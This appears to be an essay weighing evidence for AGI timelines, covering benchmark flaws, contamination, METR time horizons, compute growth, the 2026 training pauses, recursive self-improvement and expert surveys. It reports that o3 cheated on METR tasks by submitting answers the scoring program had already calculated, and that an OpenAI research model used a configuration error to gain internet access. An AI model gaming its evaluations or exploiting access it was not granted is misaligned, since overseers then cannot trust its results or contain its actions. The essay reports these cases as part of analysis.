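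Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects. The best models scored under 10% when it came out in January 2025, and that November Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. Part of the rise may come from how the organisers chose the questions. They kept only those that the best models of the time got wrong, as Kwa and colleagues point out. A model with an even chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right would answer about 500 correctly. If the organisers discarded those, it would score 0% on the rest, but on a second try it would get about half of them right without having improved. The effect on the real exam was surely smaller, but it made the first scores understate the models' ability.

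The exam also contains mistakes. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers. A model that knew those subjects perfectly would therefore lose marks.

Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years, meaning the best models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. This is good evidence that models have improved at the kinds of problem in the tests. It is also a reason for caution about long trends, because researchers have to construct them from tests that measured different things.

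### What else can raise or lower a score

SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, shows how hard it is to interpret a score. Its 2,294 problems are bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. By early 2026, the best models scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

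In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on SWE-bench Verified because of an audit that Landgrebe and Smith describe. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Their training data had evidently included the answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

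The two faults push scores in opposite directions. About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are flawed. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. Contamination can raise a model's score above what its ability warrants. So the audit shows that small differences near the top of the scale meant very little, but not that models are worse at programming than their scores suggested.

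SWE-bench Pro was meant to reduce contamination, partly by using private commercial code. Leading models initially scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the drop came from the new test's longer and harder problems, so the difference can't be used to measure memorisation.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that contamination makes test scores weaker evidence of ability. They cite a review of 55 studies which found that no method detects contamination reliably in all circumstances. When researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, some models could guess it, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is true of public tests, but much less so of private ones or of problems nobody had solved, such as open problems in mathematics, whose answers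 can't be in the training data.

A developer can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If twenty equally good versions get slightly different scores by chance, the highest score will overstate how good they are.

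Models sometimes cheat as well. In 2025 METR found that o3 did so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of machine-learning tasks. In one case it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and submitted that. METR now searches for such cases with keywords and language models, and people review the suspicious ones. But there is no ideal way to score them, because counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have done honestly. METR had this problem again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in June 2026 it said its figures for that model were not robust.

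A 50% success rate is also far below what most jobs require. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Even 80% is low for work with many stages, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil the whole project. On the curve in the earlier example, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 17 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

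### Results on real work

Most work differs from METR's tasks in ways that make it harder for a machine. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no knowledge of earlier conversations or of how a particular company does things. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a few changes that METR needed in its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software, and the models' results matched what one would expect from the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for other work, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take an experienced employee between 53 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes.

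AI work can also pass a test without being usable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions.

The argument from trends is weaker if models improve more slowly on real work than on tests. If their performance on real work only lags by a constant amount of time, the predicted dates just move later. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence for a constant lag. They scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at about the same rate as on the less messy ones.

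Naam thinks newer evidence from inside AI companies points the other way. OpenAI has published how often its models succeed at research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind has published similar data for a single period. From these data, Naam concludes that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He calculates that extrapolating METR's trend would give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

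The difference between contractors and experienced staff might explain much of this gap. If it accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, a factor of about two to seven remains for messier work and everything else. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay the dates by only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months.

But Naam also says that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening. This is the most serious evidence against the argument, because a slower rate could delay the dates by decades. It isn't conclusive, since four months is a short period and researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they give it harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate could stay flat.

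Tests based on paid work give very different results depending on the tasks. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. The tasks come from 44 occupations and include writing a legal brief or a nursing plan. The best model at the time did as well as the professional or better on just under half the tasks, and that December OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, uses complete freelance projects such as animations and architectural plans. The best AI agent tested produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Newer models have surely improved on that figure, but the contrast is still informative because the two tests came out within two months of each other and both used work that somebody had been paid to do. A GDPval task comes with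 the relevant documents and requires one piece of work, whereas a freelance project may involve many files and several kinds of software.

Studies of programmers also find smaller effects than test scores might suggest. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers didn't want to work without AI, which made the new results hard to interpret. METR still thought AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads hadn't risen to match.

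This doesn't necessarily mean that the extra code was bad. Suppose a team spends five days on each release, two writing code and three on things like deciding what to build and checking that it works. If the team writes code 2.8 times as fast, it saves about 1.3 days and can produce 35% more releases. An AGI could do the other three days' work too, so slow growth in output is some evidence that present systems can't yet do the whole job. But output also depends on how companies organise their work and how much software people want, so it is a poor measure of what a model could do.

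### Do the tasks represent the whole range?

The argument also needs the premise that the tasks on the graph represent the whole range of tasks AGI would have to do. Without that premise, a rising line shows only that machines are getting better at the tasks researchers chose to measure. Researchers tend to choose tasks that a computer can score, because they need thousands of results. Those tasks also suit reinforcement learning best, so the usual tests probably overrepresent what developers can most easily improve.

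An average over many tasks can hide slow progress on some of them. Suppose that models start with a one-hour horizon on both checkable work and work that requires judgement, and that the horizon doubles every four months on checkable work but only every two years on the rest. After four years, the horizon would be 4,096 hours on checkable work and four hours on work that requires judgement. AGI has to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, so its arrival date depends on the slowest important ability. Extrapolating from the fastest ability would give a date that is too early, even if the extrapolation were accurate for that ability.

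In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

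A defender of the argument can reply that abilities tend to improve together. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, though all of those tasks were related to software or research. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of very different lengths. Models have been weak at using a computer through its screen, for example, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on one test of this, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also scored much higher within six months on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games at which they had failed almost completely in March 2026.

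This makes it likely that machines will go on improving at most things people can measure, but it gives much less support to any particular date. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a thousandth as long as software's and grows at the same rate, it needs ten doublings to reach software's current level, which would take over three years at the four-month pace. On the middle row of the table, software would reach a horizon of one working year in summer 2028 and the other field would reach it in late 2031. Nobody has yet measured work that depends on judgement for long enough to tell whether machines are improving at it as quickly.

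## Will the effort continue, and could AI speed it up?

Losses have fallen and test scores have risen while developers kept using more chips, money and researchers. These trends will continue only if people keep supplying these things, which depends partly on the persistence premise that people will keep trying and nothing will stop them first. AI might also do some of the research itself.

### The argument from incentives

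The last steps of AI Impacts' argument support the persistence premise. They come to this:

1. Machines that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least roughly as much as the world's labour market.
2. The people who built them would keep a substantial part of this value.
3. So people have a large incentive to build them.
4. If people can build something and have a large incentive to, they probably will.

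Step 2 needs a defence, because a product can be very valuable to the world and still earn its maker little. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the following year, partly because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve. AI Impacts defends the step by analogy with other commercial software, whose makers usually keep a good share of the value.

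The analogy is reasonable, but AI developers may find it harder to keep their share. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, so a company may not have long to profit from a breakthrough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than they earn for their developers.

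OpenAI is still losing money. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion. The effort therefore depends on investors staying confident. This doesn't refute step 3, because investors pay for profits they expect later, and OpenAI had just raised another $11 billion.

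Legal or social consequences of the kind AI Impacts mentions have outweighed financial incentives before. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although they still produced valuable electricity. But other countries kept theirs running, so the technology survived.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms need about a third as much computation to reach the same performance. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so each year it grows by a factor of

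1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation that the largest training runs use.

Small changes to these factors make a big difference within a few years.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25 times | 1,400 times |
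| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | 11,000 times |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 90 times |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year | 2.25 times | 11 times |

The factor for algorithms is especially uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of sixfold improvement a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite others that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model.

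Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, which they may not be. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has depended on growing amounts of computation. One study they cite found that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If spending stopped growing, the last row of the table might therefore be more realistic than the one above it.

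### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates the largest training run that each input would allow by the end of the decade. The last column of the table shows when runs would reach that size if they kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | When the trend would reach it |
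|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | late 2029 |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | end of 2030 |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | mid-2031 |
| Delays as signals pass through the model | 3 × 10³¹ | mid-2033 |

By this estimate, power runs short first, in about three years. The dates are rough because Epoch gave wide ranges around its figures and all four limits will probably keep rising after 2030. Epoch also made the estimates before reinforcement learning took up much of developers' computing.

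According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026 and saw no evidence that algorithms, computation or data would seriously hold the company back in the next 12 months. But METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

The limit on data is the hardest to put a date on. Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, but a program can check who has won a game of Go. It is less clear how a model could generate good data about tasks whose results are harder to check,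 such as managing a difficult colleague.

Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate it multiplies by almost a hundred in five years, so a company that spends $50 billion a year now would have to spend about $4.9 trillion, roughly the annual output of Germany. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report from The Information, says OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. That plan assumes its revenue will triple in 2027, to $105 billion. Unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, spending growth will probably have to slow by the early 2030s.

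A shortage of any of these inputs would slow progress but would not necessarily stop it. Even if spending levelled off, chips and algorithms could keep improving.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers could also choose to stop, which Chalmers calls disinclination. In 2026, two developers temporarily paused some of their training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that the company had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Anthropic reported in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier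 reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed. Two days after the essay, Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and that Congress is too divided to act.

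Trump hadn't changed his position by late November. He told a summit in Shenzhen that people should watch the risks of AI, but that the United States opposes any attempt to restrict or hold back its development, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026).

Others continue to call for limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a set level of ability, measured partly by loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

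So far, the incentives to continue have mostly outweighed calls to slow down. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, the period when Amodei called for a slowdown, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This suggests that a developer who wants to slow down will find it hard to do so alone. It doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because he had asked for a coordinated slowdown and didn't get one.

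### Delay and prevention

A delay affects only the claim that AGI will arrive by a certain date. To defeat the claim that it will eventually arrive, something has to permanently stop everyone who could build it.

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, so the common objection that China would simply carry on is largely wrong. Chinese developers learn from American models and use methods that American companies have already proved. Without this help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If this is right, one country could delay AGI more than most people assume, but the argument gives no reason to expect the delay to be permanent.

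A permanent ban would also get harder to enforce. If better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of training by a factor of 4.5 each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $540,000 in five years. Governments would have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful, unless they had restricted research on chips and algorithms too. The ban would also have to survive changes of government. If a worldwide ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only an 8% chance of lasting 50 years.

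The persistence premise is therefore safer in an argument that allows centuries, as Chalmers's does, than in a forecast for 2030. A ten-year ban is easy to imagine and would make the forecast wrong, but it would barely affect Chalmers's argument. A catastrophe that ended advanced technology for good would defeat both.

### Good's argument

AI might make up for a shortage of money or researchers if it could do the research itself. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

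This argument doesn't show that machines will reach human level, because it assumes a machine that is already far above it. Chalmers pointed out that the process could begin with a system below human level. A program that can't run a business or write a good novel might still improve the method for training its successor. If each successor could improve the method further, the series might reach human level even if people never made the last few discoveries.

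Both versions assume that the improvements stay large, and this is their weak point. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale, the second designs one 5 points better than itself, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said it would, but none ever gets 20 points ahead of the first.

### When progress feeds itself

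*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow with each cycle of development, and if it is below 1, they fade.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate something similar by multiplying three quantities. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in computation or staff, if

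return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

where the terms mean the following.

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues take this to be about 1.
- The effect of AI on research is the extra research productivity that comes from raising AI by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
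- The effect of algorithms on AI is the number of points that better algorithms add to the index. By their figure, about 6.5, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

The middle quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that this quantity has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

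The table shows what this means if developers first triple the efficiency of their algorithms and then keep their staff and computers fixed. It treats the percentages as continuously compounded rates. Each later row shows the gain made possible by the gain in the row before it.

| Round | 9% per point | 20% per point |
|---|---|---|
| First gain | 3 times | 3 times |
| Second | 1.9 times | 4.2 times |
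| Third | 1.5 times | 6.4 times |
| Fourth | 1.2 times | 11 times |

At 9%, the gains shrink towards nothing and together come to about a 14-fold improvement, while at 20% each gain is larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and say that the 9% figure has been rising. It also dates from September 2026, before METR's study of Anthropic.

Even a number above 1 might not stay there. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and the process that AI can't improve accounts for nearly all of what remains. Some processes are also close to their limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to produce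 "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then slows down.

### What the companies' figures show

Companies have published several signs that AI is speeding up their research, but the most dramatic ones are the least informative. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In informal polls this October, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%.

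How fast the models improve is a better measure. Until recently, Anthropic's figures hadn't established a sustained doubling of pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure, which includes unreleased models, is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says the overall speed-up could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

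The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The speed-up has lasted only about a year, a short time for judging whether it is sustained.

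METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause it. People still direct the work, mostly using the models as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

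OpenAI's data show a sharper change. The company measured how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the models' prediction error (loss) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation. The sample also contains only code, so a model trained on more code would predict it better even if it had improved at nothing else.

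Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when a model with slightly lower loss suddenly began to produce important results. He thinks something similar could happen in 2027 with research on how to train models. This is possible, but a computer can check many proofs quickly, whereas testing a new training method takes time and a lot of computing.

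A doubling of pace is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining. AI can make research faster while money and computation are also growing, even if progress would slow once that growth stopped. *Recursive Criticality* also distinguishes faster research from self-sustaining feedback, and adds that feedback could become self-sustaining before anyone noticed an acceleration.

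### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume far too much growth. In one model he discusses, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims of such growth need correspondingly strong evidence, and that showing the growth is possible or has begun isn't enough.

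Rapid growth often slows down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population, which had been growing faster and faster, and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end companies needed eighteen times as much research to keep up that pace as they had at the start. Similarly, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

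This is a serious objection to Good's word "unquestionably". But Cunningham and colleagues already allow for it in their first quantity, because they estimate the return to research from AI's own record. We can't tell from the history of chips and drugs whether the productivity of AI research will grow faster than its problems get harder. That history does make it reasonable to expect the return to fall below their estimate of 1 eventually, and AI would then have to help even more to keep progress accelerating.

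The claim Thorstad disputes is also much stronger than the claim that AGI will arrive. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that they will then quickly become many times more intelligent than people. If present systems are already fairly near human level, a period of rapid improvement could get them there even if it later slowed.

For AGI, it matters more which abilities the feedback would improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and show that progress on the narrow abilities could accelerate without faster progress on the broad ones. An AI system could get steadily better at making training cheaper while remaining poor at tasks for which nobody has good data. METR's estimate doesn't rule this out, because the index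 it used measures tasks that are easy to check. Faster research would improve the remaining abilities only if a lack of research is holding them back. If models need years of records of how people handle disputes or manage projects, those records would still have to be collected.

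## How much weight do expert forecasts and past predictions deserve?

Few people have time to examine all these premises, so many judge by experts' predictions instead. Some believe that AGI is coming because experts expect it, while others dismiss the idea because experts have wrongly predicted it before.

### Predictions that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Chalmers lists several similar forecasts. Also in 1965, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected a "singularity", meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, by 2021. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that hasn't ended yet.

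Chalmers thinks these failures should make us more cautious, because many of the early predictions weren't obviously unreasonable at the time. Simon had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected similar methods to work for everything else. A forecaster today who extrapolates from programming to every other kind of work could be making the same mistake.

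The failed predictions are a reason to trust the same forecasters' next estimates less, but they are only weak evidence against machines becoming generally intelligent later.

### Doubts that failed

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, executives, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and earlier models had collectively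 solved three of them. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons look too low as well. In spring 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. (Naam puts it at four hours.) The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from an hour and a half to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, so their forecast implies about one doubling every two years, when recent doublings had taken a few months.

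Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* finds that they were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most respondents had worked or studied in AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

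Having been right about 2025 isn't enough to show that someone is probably right about 2030. Predicting next year's test scores mainly requires a good sense of the trend, but dating AGI also requires knowing how far along the trend it lies, and nobody's record on benchmarks tests that.

### The newest forecasts

AI Impacts published its fourth survey of researchers in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

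The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and earn points for accuracy. The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in that year. Its latest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

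| Forecast | Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
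| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | The first general AI | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The group itself | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

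The first two rows are hard to reconcile because the second date is 56 years later than the first. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later. AI Impacts defines the question about occupations by what machines "could be built" to do, so it doesn't require economic deployment, as Sarma and colleagues say it does. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so the participants didn't necessarily contradict themselves. It seems more likely that the word "occupation" made people think of surgeons and priests, while "task" made them think of something smaller.

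The way a question is phrased affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given chance, such as 50%, of being feasible, and asks others for the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing can move the median by 10 to 15 years. On Metaculus, the question with the later date also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so someone who expects robots to lag behind will give a later answer even if they think just as highly of language models.

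### If it happens before 2100

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' date for AGI is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often omit this assumption and quote the result as "experts expect AGI in 2050".

Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to remove the assumption gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance then reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years later than with the assumption. This calculation is rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

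The survey's definition is also demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article instead describes a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. A machine that was better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best one might meet the first definition and fail the second.

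A question about what a panel will agree on can eventually be settled, but the answers are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". It first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share and the probability can differ a lot, because someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid.

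### Will scaling be enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive, though critics of AI forecasts often cite its 76% figure. A researcher could expect AGI in 2032 by a new method and still be among the 76%. "Current approaches" also meant something different in early 2025, when reinforcement learning for reasoning had only just become prominent.

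In a smaller survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 18% must have given both answers, so researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't necessarily expect it to take long. The exact percentages are unreliable because the sample is small.

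### Who answers, and what they gain

A 10% response rate matters mainly if the people who replied were not typical. For example, if half of all researchers expect AGI soon, and they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about it, two thirds of the replies will come from them. AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias in its previous survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics it could check, such as seniority, but less so about opinions. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to and have seen the newest models.

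Researchers at AI companies have their own biases, since their employers raise money on the promise of AGI and people who think it is far off may be less likely to join. In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but six months later it wasn't doing so across the industry. People who forecast AGI full-time usually chose this work because they already thought it might come soon. Academics may be slow to accept that large companies have overtaken them. Superforecasters have the best records, but mostly on questions resolved within a year or two.

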